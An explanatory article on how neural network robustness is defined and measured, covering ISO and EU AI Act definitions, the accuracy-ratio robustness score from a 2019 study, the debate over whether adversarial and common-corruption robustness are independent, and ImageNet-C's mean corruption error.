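# Robustness of neural networks as accuracy kept under a named perturbation

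## Why robustness has no single definition, and how the ratio works

In machine learning, robustness is a trained system's ability to keep working well when its inputs or operating conditions change. Developers usually test a system on data that resemble its training data. In use, it also receives data that do not, some of them from people who want it to fail. Most research on robustness concerns neural networks, which are programs made of many simple numerical units joined by weights set by training on examples.

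Researchers agree on the general idea of robustness but on little else. Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022) call robustness "ill-defined" in *A.I. Robustness*, a survey of 380 papers. Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen (2021) give one reason in *A General Framework for Defining and Optimizing Robustness*: many authors never state what they mean by the word, so readers have to infer it from the experiments. This has led to disputes that look factual but are mostly about meaning. For example, one group of researchers concluded that robustness and accuracy conflict, while another concluded that they conflict only when the altered inputs are unlike anything in the real data. Tibo and colleagues think the two groups had different properties in mind.

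One way to define robustness is to name a single perturbation and compute a robustness score, which is a model's accuracy with the perturbation divided by its accuracy without it.

### Basic terms

A classifier is a program that gives each input one label from a fixed list. An image classifier might label a photograph "cat" or "truck". In *Machine Learning Testing*, Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019) define the correctness of a classifier h as the probability that h(x), the label it gives to a future input x, matches the true label, c(x). Future data isn't available, so testers count right answers on a test set, a collection of items whose true labels are known. A model's **clean accuracy**, A_clean, is the share of unmodified test items it gets right. A classifier that labels 800 of 1,000 ordinary photographs correctly has a clean accuracy of 80%.

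A **perturbation**, φ, is a specified change to the input or the operating conditions that should not change the right answer. Darkening a photograph of a cat qualifies because the picture still shows a cat, but turning a handwritten 6 upside down does not, because the right answer becomes 9. Tibo and colleagues quantify this condition by defining a perturbation as label-preserving up to ε if the true label changes with a probability of at most ε. Most studies implicitly set ε to zero.

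**Severity** is how strongly a tester applies the perturbation. A mild blur might mix each pixel with only its nearest neighbours, while a severe one might mix it with every pixel in a wide circle around it. Severity also affects whether the original label still applies, since enough blur makes the object in any photograph unrecognisable.

A **common corruption** is a perturbation that arises without an attacker, such as the grain in a photograph taken in dim light. An **adversarial example** is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, to make a particular model err. Tocchetti and colleagues cite stickers on a road surface that misled Tesla's Autopilot.

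A **distribution shift** is a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it later receives, even if nobody has edited any item. A draft standard from the International Organization for Standardization, ISO (2025), gives the example of a speech recogniser built for German as spoken in Germany and then used by Austrians. The boundaries between these terms are loose. Some authors count common corruptions as distribution shifts, because adding grain to every photograph in a test set also makes the set differ from the training data.

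### Four choices behind a definition

The official international definition comes from ISO's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), a technical report on test methods. By this definition, an AI system is robust if it can keep performing at the same level "under any circumstances".

Zhang and colleagues start from an older glossary of software engineering, in which robustness is the degree to which a system works correctly despite invalid inputs or stressful conditions. They turn this into a subtraction. If E(S) is the correctness of a system S, and S′ is the same system after a perturbation, then

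r = E(S) − E(S′)

and a small r means a robust system. For attacks they give a separate definition, local adversarial robustness. A classifier h has this property at an input x if h(x′) = h(x) for every altered input x′ within a distance δ of x.

Tibo and colleagues define a classifier's robustness at an input x as the probability that the classifier gives the same label to x and to a copy of x altered at random by a given rule. Averaging this probability over many inputs gives a score for the whole classifier.

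| Definition | What changes | How far | Average or worst case | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO, 2021 | Inputs, hardware, other circumstances | No limit | Every case, read literally | Level of performance |
| Zhang and colleagues, general | Data, learning program or software framework | Open | Average | Accuracy |
| Zhang and colleagues, local adversarial | One input | Up to distance δ | Worst case | Prediction |
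| Tibo and colleagues | Inputs, by a chosen random rule | Set by the rule | Either | Prediction |

Definitions of robustness also differ in what is allowed to change. A note to the ISO definition extends it to hardware failure, although the report itself mostly deals with inputs. Zhang and colleagues allow changes to the training data or the code. The definition that Tocchetti and colleagues report as the general one concerns errors in the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. Such errors arise when engineers move a network to a chip that stores numbers less precisely, which they often do, and the 2025 ISO draft recommends checking the network again after the move. A network that passes this check may still lose accuracy on images taken in fog.

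A definition of robustness that sets a distance limit also needs a way to measure distance. Three measures are common for images. L0 is the number of pixel values that differ between the original and the copy, L2 is the straight-line distance between the two lists of pixel values, and L∞ is the largest change to any one value. Painting one pixel of a black photograph white is a tiny change by L0 but the largest possible change by L∞. Brightening every pixel by one step is a tiny change by L∞ but the largest possible by L0, because every value changes. Whether a change counts as small therefore depends on the measure as well as the limit.

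**Average or worst case.** If a classifier keeps its label on 99.9% of the slightly altered copies of a photograph, the average version of the measure in Tibo and colleagues' framework is 0.999. The strict version is 0, because it counts an input only if practically all its copies keep the label. The average suits random camera noise, which will almost always produce a copy that keeps the label. An attacker searches for the remaining 0.1%, so the strict version is the relevant one against attacks.

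**Accuracy or prediction.** Tibo and colleagues insist that robustness is independent of accuracy. A classifier that answers "cat" to every input never changes its answer, so it is as robust as a classifier can be, both by their definition and by the local adversarial one. They accept this deliberately, though it looks absurd if "robust" is meant as praise, because they want to keep the two quantities separate so that nobody mistakes a gain in one for a gain in the other.

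The 2025 ISO draft distinguishes a performance drop, which is a loss of accuracy or a similar measure, from stability, which means that the output does not change at all. Stability is easier to test because the tester does not need to know the correct output. For example, a tester can swap two neighbouring letters in a sentence and check whether the output changes.

Accuracy under a perturbation and the rate at which predictions change don't determine each other, but the second limits how low the first can fall. Tibo and colleagues prove that if a classifier has clean accuracy α, the perturbation changes the true label with probability at most ε, and the prediction changes with probability δ, then accuracy under the perturbation is at least α − ε − δ. This holds because a perturbed answer can be wrong only if the original answer was wrong, the true label changed, or the prediction changed,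 and the probabilities of these three events add up to at most (1 − α) + ε + δ. For example, if clean accuracy is 80%, the perturbation never changes the true label, and 10% of predictions change, then accuracy under the perturbation is at least 70%.

Accuracy can stay the same even when many predictions change. If a perturbation spoils 100 of the classifier's 800 right answers out of 1,000 and corrects 100 of its wrong ones, accuracy is still 80%, yet at least 200 predictions have changed. This may not matter to someone who only needs a reliable total, but it matters a good deal to a patient whose diagnosis depends on which scanner the hospital used that day.

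### From "any circumstances" to a claim that can fail

No existing system satisfies the literal ISO wording, which requires a system to maintain its performance under "any circumstances". For example, no image classifier will maintain its performance if someone covers the camera. Reading the phrase as "any reasonable circumstances" leaves readers to decide which circumstances are reasonable, and they will disagree.

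Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, make this objection to European law. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems, such as certain systems in healthcare, hiring and policing, to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but it sets no metric or threshold. Tamponi and colleagues argue that the usual definitions of robustness, including ISO's, share the idea of stable performance, which is too abstract to test until someone specifies which performance must remain stable ("robustness of what") and which changes it must withstand ("robustness to what"). Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, also try to connect the Act's legal terms with the vocabulary of machine-learning research.

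Tamponi and colleagues compare two medical studies that tested robustness in different ways. In both, researchers trained a neural network to detect disease in images and compared the same statistic before and after a change, a measure of how well the network separates positive from negative cases. One team tested a network that detects kidney cancer in tissue slides against six kinds of deliberate attack, each at three strengths. The other trained a network to detect signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, then tested it on X-rays from the United States. Either team could call its network robust after a good result, but a hospital could not use that result to predict how the network would do in the other team's test.

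As of December 2026, the AI Act's high-risk rules do not yet apply. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) says they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products that other EU laws already regulate. An amending regulation of 2026 postponed the original dates, partly because the harmonised technical standards were late. A system that conforms to one of these standards is legally presumed to comply. By October 2026 only one had appeared, on quality management, so Tamponi and colleagues are mistaken when they call the 2021 ISO report a harmonised standard. A non-binding guide from the Spanish AI agency AESIA still refers to a planned joint standard on accuracy and robustness. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN, says work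 on a separate robustness standard began on 4 August 2026.

The 2025 ISO draft partly meets the objection. It repeats the phrase "under any circumstances", but its procedure makes little use of it. The organisation first specifies the perturbations that the system should withstand, including their intensity. It must also set a threshold before the test. If the drop in performance stays below the threshold, the system counts as robust to that perturbation. The draft leaves the choice of perturbations and thresholds to the organisation, so a developer can still choose lenient ones, but the procedure creates a written record of the choice, which others can object to.

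A tester might claim that a classifier keeps at least 90% of its clean accuracy when random noise of a stated strength is added to every photograph in a stated test set. A second laboratory can repeat the measurement, and if it finds 70%, the claim is false. The statement "this classifier is robust" cannot be tested this way because it does not specify the perturbation, the test set or how much accuracy must be kept.

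The drawback of this precision is that developers who know the metric can improve it without improving much else, for example by training a network on exactly the noise that the test uses. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) describes metrics as "imperfect proxies" for requirements such as robustness, each of which captures only part of what people want. The paper argues that the AI Act nevertheless assumes an accurate metric for every requirement. Of the 74 papers that Roth and colleagues reviewed, 62 tried to improve the extra metric they measured, and 48 examined how this affected other metrics. A score for one named perturbation is therefore evidence about that perturbation, and claims about others need further evidence.

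### The robustness score

**Perturbed accuracy**, A_φ, is the share of test items that the model gets right after perturbation φ. The robustness score, which got its name from a study in 2019, is

R = A_φ / A_clean

for one model and one named perturbation. If a classifier gets 80% of clean photographs right and 60% of foggy ones, then R = 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. The **relative loss** is 1 − R, here 0.25, which means that fog removes a quarter of the clean accuracy. The subtraction that Zhang and colleagues use gives 20 percentage points for the same classifier. Dividing those 20 points by the clean accuracy of 80% gives the relative loss again, so the two measures use the same data and differ only in scale.

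The formula settles two of the four choices: accuracy is what must stay the same, and the score is an average over test items. The other two, what changes and how far, depend on φ, and R has no meaning until both are stated. The perturbation can also be an attack, in which case the score averages over the most damaging version of each item that the attacker found.

R compares the total number of right answers before and after the perturbation, so R = 0.75 doesn't necessarily mean that three quarters of the original right answers are still right. Suppose the classifier gets 800 clean photographs right. In the fog, it might get 560 of those right, plus 40 that it used to get wrong. The total is 600 and R is 0.75, but only 70% of the original right answers are still right.

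R cannot fall below 0, because accuracy cannot be negative, but in practice it often stays well above 0. With five equally common classes, random guessing is right 20% of the time, so a perturbation that reduces a classifier from 80% accuracy to random guessing still leaves an R of 0.25. An attack can push R lower, because an attacker can steer the classifier towards wrong answers.

R can exceed 1. Perturbed accuracy cannot be higher than 100%, so R is at most 1 / A_clean. This limit is 1.25 for a model with 80% clean accuracy, 2 for one with 50%, and 1 for one with 100%. A score slightly above 1 may be due to chance. For example, R is 1.005 if a model gets 800 answers right before the perturbation and 804 after it.

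Larger excesses can have a real cause that has little to do with robustness. The 2025 ISO draft mentions a speech recogniser intended for a public that is half male and half female but used where 80% of the speakers are men. Suppose it transcribes 90% of men's sentences correctly and 70% of women's. Its accuracy is 80% on the balanced test set and 86% in service, so R is 1.075. The recogniser transcribes neither men's nor women's sentences more accurately than before, and it is still less accurate for women.

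R also doesn't show how accurate a model is overall. A model that falls from 80% to 60% has an R of 0.75, and so does one that falls from 40% to 30%, although the second is less accurate in both clear weather and fog. Readers therefore need A_clean alongside R. An alternative measure, effective robustness, is a model's accuracy on a shifted test set minus the accuracy predicted from its score on the standard test set.

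## The 2019 study that defined the score and summed it

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) introduced the robustness score in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, a workshop paper from the University of Grenoble Alpes and the French IT company Atos. They had noticed that some papers about attacks shortened "adversarial robustness" to "robustness", as if there were no other kind. They wanted to know whether networks that resist attacks also cope better with ordinary problems such as blur, and vice versa. Other researchers had found that networks trained against attacks rely on parts of an image similar to those people rely on, which gave some reason to think such networks might also tolerate what people tolerate.

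The authors remark that "the definition of robustness is not a consensus", and their solution is to name the perturbation every time. For one perturbation they compute R = A_φ / A_clean. For a **perturbation set** S, a list of perturbations, they add up the scores:

R_S = Σ R_φ, over every φ in S

A network that loses no accuracy on any of ten perturbations gets a sum of 10. The sum depends on the number of perturbations, and the authors report the mean in their tables instead.

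### The networks and the images

The experiments required about two dozen trained networks, and training against attacks is slow, so Laugros and colleagues used a small part of ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. They merged related ImageNet classes into five (birds, dogs, insects, primates and fish) and cut the larger ones to leave 10,000 images in each. With five equally common classes, **chance accuracy**, the accuracy of random guessing, is 20%.

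The published scores come from ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier with 18 layers. The authors repeated the experiments with the deeper ResNet-50 and reached the same conclusions. Their "standard model" is a ResNet-18 trained only on unmodified photographs, and its clean accuracy is 0.83. For the other networks, they added altered photographs to the training data, which is called data augmentation.

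### Ten corruptions out of seventeen

How well a total over many corruptions measures robustness depends on which corruptions it includes. Laugros and colleagues objected to the best-known list, the benchmark ImageNet-C, because it contains three kinds of noise and four kinds of blur but no rotations, translations or hidden objects. They drew up their own list by three rules, which they call completeness, virulence and non-overlapping.

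Completeness means that the list should cover most of what a camera meets in practice. The authors considered video surveillance, production lines and self-driving cars, and arrived at seventeen candidates:

- Gaussian, salt-and-pepper and speckle noise
- defocus, motion, zoom and glass blur
- rotation, translation (moving the picture within its frame) and vertical flips
- obstructions, which hide part of the picture
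- changes in brightness, contrast and colour
- electrical interference, quantization (rounding pixel values to fewer levels) and JPEG compression

Most of these perturbations have an obvious physical cause. For example, an overheated sensor produces Gaussian noise, and a part lying upside down on a production line appears vertically flipped in the image.

Virulence means that a corruption must do noticeable harm. The authors tested the standard model on the candidates and dropped quantization and JPEG compression because it scored above 0.97 on both. They gave no cut-off, and obstructions stayed on the list with a score of 0.95.

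Whether a corruption is harmless depends on how strongly the tester applies it. A year later, the same researchers' *Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2020) used ImageNet-C's five levels of JPEG compression and 100 classes instead of five classes. A standard ResNet-50 scored only 0.80 on JPEG. The virulence rule also relies on the standard model alone, although a corruption that barely affects one network may badly affect another. In the 2020 experiments, a training method from a different group lowered the JPEG score from 0.80 to 0.63 while raising the scores for most other corruptions.

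Non-overlapping means that no kind of robustness should count more than once. **Overlap** is the degree to which training against one perturbation also protects against another. To test for overlap, the authors trained three networks, each on a different kind of noise, and tested all of them on all three kinds. The standard model scored between 0.79 and 0.87, while each noise-trained network scored at least 0.96 on every kind, including the two it had not been trained on. They did the same with four networks and four kinds of blur, where the standard model scored between 0.61 and 0.80 and the blur-trained networks scored at least 0.89. The authors judged overlap by inspecting these scores, without a formula, and kept one noise (Gaussian) and one blur (defocus). They saw no overlap among the other candidates, so ten corruptions remained.

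### How strong each corruption was

Every corruption except the vertical flip has a range of severities. The authors started with a tiny change and gradually increased it. They set the minimum severity where the standard model's accuracy began to fall and the maximum where the picture became "visually disturbing for humans". For obstructions, this gave a square covering between 5% and 15% of the image size.

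The top of the range is subjective, so another laboratory following the same procedure would probably get a different range. In 2020 the researchers replaced the procedure for rotation, translation, colour and obstruction. The range now began where a standard ResNet-50 lost 5% of accuracy and ended where it lost 30%. For rotation, this gave angles from 8 to 40 degrees. This version is easier to repeat, but the standard network's own scores on these four corruptions, which ran from 0.68 to 0.78, mostly reflect the limits that the researchers chose. Another network's scores on the same images can still be informative.

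The 2019 paper reports two different scores for the standard model on defocus blur. The score is 0.61 in the overlap test and 0.78 in the later tables, which list the corruption as "blur", though the authors say it is the same defocus blur. With a clean accuracy of 0.83, these scores correspond to accuracies of about 51% and 65%. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The authors may have run the overlap test with a stronger blur, before they settled the severity ranges, but this is a guess. The Gaussian noise score is 0.81 in both places. Replacing 0.78 with 0.61 would lower the standard model's mean over the ten corruptions from 0.85 to 0.83, a larger change than most of the differences in means that the paper uses to support its main conclusion.

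### Training on the corruptions

The authors trained one network, the "fully augmented" model, on all ten corruptions. Its mean score was 0.97, against 0.85 for the standard model. The score rose from 0.72 to 0.96 for colour changes, from 0.81 to 0.96 for Gaussian noise, and from 0.78 to 0.92 for vertical flips.

A network trained on the test's own corruptions should do well on them, so this result is little evidence of robustness to corruptions in general. The authors therefore trained more networks, each on all the corruptions except one, and tested each network on the corruption left out. The network trained without Gaussian noise scored 0.83 on it, compared with 0.81 for the standard model. For brightness the figures were 0.97 and 0.94. The authors report a slight gain for every omitted corruption and conclude that training on a varied set also helps with corruptions outside that set.

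The gains are small enough that a drop in clean accuracy could account for them. The standard model has a score of 0.81 and gets 83% of clean images right, so it gets about 67% of noisy images right (0.81 × 0.83 = 0.67). A second network that also got 67% of noisy images right but only 81% of clean ones would score 0.83 (0.67 / 0.81) without recognising noisy images any better. The tables omit the clean accuracies of the augmented networks, so readers cannot tell whether this happened.

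### Attacks

The attacks in the study use the network's gradient, which shows, for each pixel value, whether raising it would make the network's error larger or smaller. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel value by the same small amount ε in the harmful direction:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here x is the image, y its true label and L the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answer is. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. The authors also used a "least likely" version of both attacks, which steers the network towards the class it gives the lowest probability. They chose ε at random between 0.01 and 0.1. Pixel values ran from −1 to 1, so no pixel changed by more than 5% of the full range.

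In a white-box attack, the attacker computes the gradient from the target network. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the target and computes the gradient from another network, here one with a different design called VGG. The altered images often still fool the target. **Adversarial training** is data augmentation with attacked images, and the authors trained four networks this way, one for each type of attack.

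| Network | FGSM, black-box | PGD, black-box | FGSM, white-box | PGD, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Fully augmented | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Trained on FGSM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Trained on PGD | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

Adversarial training helped a great deal, even against attacks the network had not been trained on. Training on the ten common corruptions did not help. The fully augmented model scored within 0.02 of the standard model on each of the eight tests, counting the least-likely versions. The black-box results are more convincing, because a score of 0.68 leaves plenty of room for improvement and these attacks are mild enough that even a modest benefit should have been visible.

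The authors then tested the four adversarially trained networks on the ten common corruptions ("LL" marks the least-likely versions):

| Corruption | Standard | FGSM | FGSM-LL | PGD | PGD-LL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Interference | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Obstruction | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Blur | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
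| Contrast | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Brightness | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Colour | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Translation | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Rotation | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Vertical flip | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Mean | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The means are practically equal, and the fully augmented model fails against attacks. Laugros and colleagues conclude from these results that adversarial robustness and robustness to common corruptions are "independent attributes", and they say in the abstract that they prove it.

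### Are the two kinds of robustness independent?

The means support the conclusion that adversarial training has no bearing on common corruptions, but the individual scores do not. If the conclusion were right, each row of the table would be roughly constant. Instead, all four adversarially trained networks gained at least 0.10 on noise and at least 0.13 on blur, and all four lost at least 0.09 on contrast and 0.06 on translation. Four separately trained networks are unlikely to show the same pattern by chance. The gains and losses cancel out over this set of ten corruptions, but a set with more noises and fewer colour changes would have given a different mean.

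Earlier in 2019, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) had argued almost the opposite in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. They hold that errors under attack and errors in random noise are two signs of the same weakness. Their argument is geometric. An image is a point in a space with one dimension for each pixel value, and some regions of this space contain the points that the classifier gets wrong. Random noise moves the image in a random direction, while an attack moves it straight towards the nearest error. If the boundary of the error region is flat, the distance d to the nearest error follows from the error rate μ in Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ:

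d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, d is about 0.23. CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs common in this research, has 3,072 values per image, and at that size the noise itself moves an image by about 5.54. An error rate of only 1% in noise therefore implies an error more than 20 times closer than the typical noisy image. Real networks don't have flat boundaries, but the ones that Ford and colleagues measured came close to the formula. A network that makes fewer errors in noise should then also be harder to attack, and the reverse.

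This is a good explanation of the noise row in the 2019 table, but it does not extend to corruptions that are nothing like random noise. Ford and colleagues found that their adversarially trained network improved on noise and blur. On the most severe loss of contrast, however, it classified 55.3% of images correctly, compared with 85.7% for an ordinary network.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) proposed a reason in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. Any image combines gradual changes (low frequencies) with abrupt changes from one pixel to the next (high frequencies). Noise adds a lot of high-frequency content, and many blurs remove it, whereas fog and loss of contrast mostly alter the low frequencies. Yin and colleagues think adversarial training makes a network rely less on high frequencies and more on low ones, which makes it more accurate on noisy images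 but less accurate on foggy ones.

To test this, they added noise of a fixed total size but restricted it to a chosen band of frequencies. The ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one when the noise was in the lowest frequencies, but did far worse when it was in the high frequencies. But matching the frequencies of a corruption in training is not enough to protect a network. When they trained a network on noise with the same frequency profile as fog, accuracy in the densest fog fell from 74% to 46%. Frequency also does little to explain why translation scores fell in the 2019 table.

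The strength of the training attack also matters. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) noted in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* that earlier researchers had mostly used existing adversarially trained networks without adjusting the attack. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a range of attack sizes and measured accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set with 15 common corruptions. Ordinary training gave 74.6%. Adversarial training gave 73.8% with the usual limit, which lets an attack change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of the full range, and 82.7% with a limit of 1/255. Compared with ordinary training, the smaller limit reduced clean accuracy only from 95.1% to 93.3%, so the robustness score rose from 0.78 to 0.89. Kireev and colleagues explain that stronger training attacks reduce clean accuracy, which then lowers accuracy on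 corrupted images. *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2022) similarly reports that networks trained against weak attacks did best on average on CIFAR-10-C.

On the same scale, the attacks in the 2019 study ranged from about 1.3/255 to 13/255, so most were much stronger than the best setting on CIFAR-10. Weaker attacks might have produced a higher mean, or they might have made little difference, because Kireev and colleagues found hardly any benefit on larger photographs. On 100 classes of ImageNet, adversarial training with attacks limited by L2 (straight-line) distance raised accuracy on corrupted images from 47.5% to 48.4%, and their own variant reached 48.8%.

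Training against weaker attacks still lowers accuracy on fog and contrast. Kireev and colleagues trained a series of networks on CIFAR-10 against attacks with different L2 limits. Accuracy in fog fell from 88.5% to 86.7% with the weakest attack, to 77.5% with the one that was best on average, and to 54.1% with the strongest. With the same three attacks, accuracy in Gaussian noise rose from 47.1% to 59.6%, 83.4% and 78.4%. Since the same change in training lowered accuracy in fog and raised it in noise, the two corruptions are not independent in the usual sense.

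In the other direction, from common corruptions to attacks, the evidence is closer to what Laugros and colleagues claimed, with some exceptions. Ford and colleagues found that training on Gaussian noise moderately improves resistance to attacks. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) also reported a slight improvement in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*. The fully augmented model in the 2019 study was trained on ten corruptions, including Gaussian noise, but became no more resistant to attacks. Perhaps the noise was too small a part of its training. On the full ImageNet, Rusak and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network did slightly worse on two types of corruption and severely worse on others. They stress that resistance to attacks does not imply resistance to common corruptions.

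Two recent papers fit this mixed picture. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compressed an image classifier's internal representation into fewer and fewer dimensions. Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C fell from 77.2% to 50.2%, in step with clean accuracy, while adversarial robustness stayed low. This suggests that corruption robustness can fall without a matching fall in adversarial robustness, although adversarial robustness had little room to fall. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) studies a different kind of shift, in which a feature that went with the right label in training no longer does in use. Earlier work had found that adversarial training can make networks worse at handling such shifts. The 2026 paper adds counterexamples with small attacks, so attack strength seems to matter there too.

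Part of the 2019 conclusion is defensible. A good score against attacks does not guarantee a good score on common corruptions, or the reverse, so a developer has to test both. But "independent" is too strong, because adversarial training reliably helps with some common corruptions and harms others. Networks can also improve on both. In 2020, Laugros and colleagues combined a form of adversarial training with Mixup, a method that blends pairs of training images and their labels. The combination raised two networks' scores on the ImageNet-C corruptions and on all five attacks tested, without lowering clean accuracy. Adversarial training alone had lowered the fog score from 0.48 to 0.15, and adding Mixup raised it above 0.48.

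### A network that guesses at random

In the 2020 paper, Laugros and colleagues also warn that a useless network can have a high robustness score. An untrained network that answers at random is right equally often on clean and corrupted images, so its score is 1, which counts as perfectly robust. They therefore check that two networks have similar clean accuracies before comparing their scores.

The 2019 comparison may not satisfy this rule, because adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. In the 2020 experiments, ordinary FGSM training lowered it from 73.3% to 65.8%. If clean accuracy fell by the same proportion in 2019, from 83% to about 75%, then a mean score of 0.85 would correspond to about 70% accuracy on corrupted images for the standard model and 63% for the adversarially trained one, a seven-point loss that the equal means would not show.

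The rule is sensible, but it removes much of the reason for dividing. If two networks have the same clean accuracy, the one with the higher perturbed accuracy also has the higher score, so a reader could rank them without computing a ratio. Dividing can change the ranking only when clean accuracies differ, and the rule is meant to discourage those comparisons. The rule also gives no margin for "similar", so readers have to judge whether a gap of four points is acceptable.

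A milder form of the same problem affects networks that work well. If a corruption reduces the standard model to guessing, its score is still

c / A_clean = 0.20 / 0.83 = 0.24

where c is chance accuracy. This is the chance floor. A score of 0.24 looks as if the network had kept a quarter of its ability, when it has kept none.

Subtracting chance accuracy from both parts of the ratio removes the floor:

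R_c = (A_φ − c) / (A_clean − c)

This chance-corrected score is 1 if the perturbation does no harm and 0 if it reduces the network to guessing. It is easy to compute from a published score. Dividing the top and bottom by A_clean gives R_c = (R − f) / (1 − f), where f is the chance floor, here 0.24. For the standard model in the 2019 study:

| Test | R | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of ten common corruptions | 0.85 | 0.80 |
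| Colour changes | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Black-box FGSM attack | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Defocus blur, in the overlap test | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| White-box FGSM attack | 0.02 | −0.29 |

The correction changes low scores the most. The standard model keeps 61% of its accuracy under the stronger blur by the original score, but only about half of its advantage over guessing. The white-box score is negative because the network is right less than 2% of the time under the attack, far less often than a guesser.

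The correction also gives different scores to some networks whose plain scores are equal. Suppose one network's accuracy falls from 80% to 60% and another's falls from 40% to 30%. With five classes, their corrected scores are 0.67 and 0.50, because the weaker network started with a smaller advantage over guessing and lost half of it.

For the random guesser, both parts of the corrected ratio are zero, so the score is undefined. This is better than a score of 1, since a network with no ability cannot lose any. For networks only slightly better than guessing, neither score means much, and the corrected score is very unstable. Suppose such a network gets 210 of 1,000 clean images right and 205 corrupted ones. Its plain score is 0.98 and its corrected score is 0.5. Five more right answers on the corrupted images would raise the corrected score to 1, and five fewer would lower it to 0.

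When some classes are more common than others, c is harder to choose, because a network that always names the most common class does better than one that guesses evenly. With many classes, the correction hardly matters. The 2020 experiments used 100 classes, so chance accuracy was 1% and the standard ResNet-50's floor was 0.01 / 0.733, or about 0.014.

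## ImageNet-C, which divides by the errors of a reference network

The robustness score divides a network's accuracy on perturbed images by its accuracy on clean ones. ImageNet-C, the standard benchmark for common corruptions, instead divides a network's errors on corrupted images by the errors that an older network, AlexNet, makes on the same images. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced ImageNet-C in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, together with ImageNet-P, a companion benchmark that measures how often predictions change.

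### The definition and the images

Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as an expected accuracy:

E_{c∼C} [ P( f(c(x)) = y ) ]

Here f is the classifier, x an image, y its true label, and c a corruption drawn from a set C about as often as it occurs in the real world. Suppose 90% of a camera's corrupted images are foggy and 10% are snowy, and a classifier gets 60% of the foggy images and 40% of the snowy ones right. Its corruption robustness is then 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 40% = 58%, regardless of its accuracy on clean images.

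The benchmark approximates the set C with 15 corruptions:

- Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- defocus, frosted-glass, motion and zoom blur
- snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness
- changes in contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 corruptions has five severities, so there are 75 corrupted copies of ImageNet's validation images, which belong to 1,000 classes. The definition calls for weighting corruptions by their real-world frequencies, but the benchmark has no estimates of these and averages over the corruptions without frequency weights. Frost on the lens is rarer than JPEG compression, for example, but its weight isn't reduced for that.

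Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 corruptions and ask anyone who does to say so clearly. This rule is meant to prevent inflated scores like that of Laugros and colleagues' fully augmented network. They supply four other corruptions for tuning: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and changes in colour saturation.

### Dividing by AlexNet's errors

Let E_{s,c} be a network's error rate, the share of images it gets wrong, on corruption c at severity s. The corruption error adds up the five severities and divides by the same sum for AlexNet:

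CE_c = Σ_s E_{s,c} / Σ_s E_{s,c}^AlexNet

The **mean corruption error**, or mCE, is the average of the 15 corruption errors, usually written as a percentage. A lower mCE is better. AlexNet's mCE is 100 by construction, and a network with an mCE of 80 makes 80% as many errors as AlexNet, on average over the corruptions.

ImageNet-C divides a network's errors by AlexNet's, which serve as a measure of difficulty, because some corruptions are harder than others. Fog often hides an object, while a change in brightness rarely does, so an error rate of 50% would be good for fog and poor for brightness. Hendrycks and Dietterich add that "any baseline will do", even one that is always wrong, in which case the mCE is the average error rate.

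Different baselines give the corruptions different weights, because an error counts for more on a corruption where the baseline makes fewer errors. AlexNet gets 56.5% of images wrong when the brightness changes and 92.3% wrong under impulse noise. Reducing a network's brightness error by one percentage point therefore lowers its mCE by 0.118 points (100 / (15 × 56.5)), while the same improvement under impulse noise lowers it by only 0.072.

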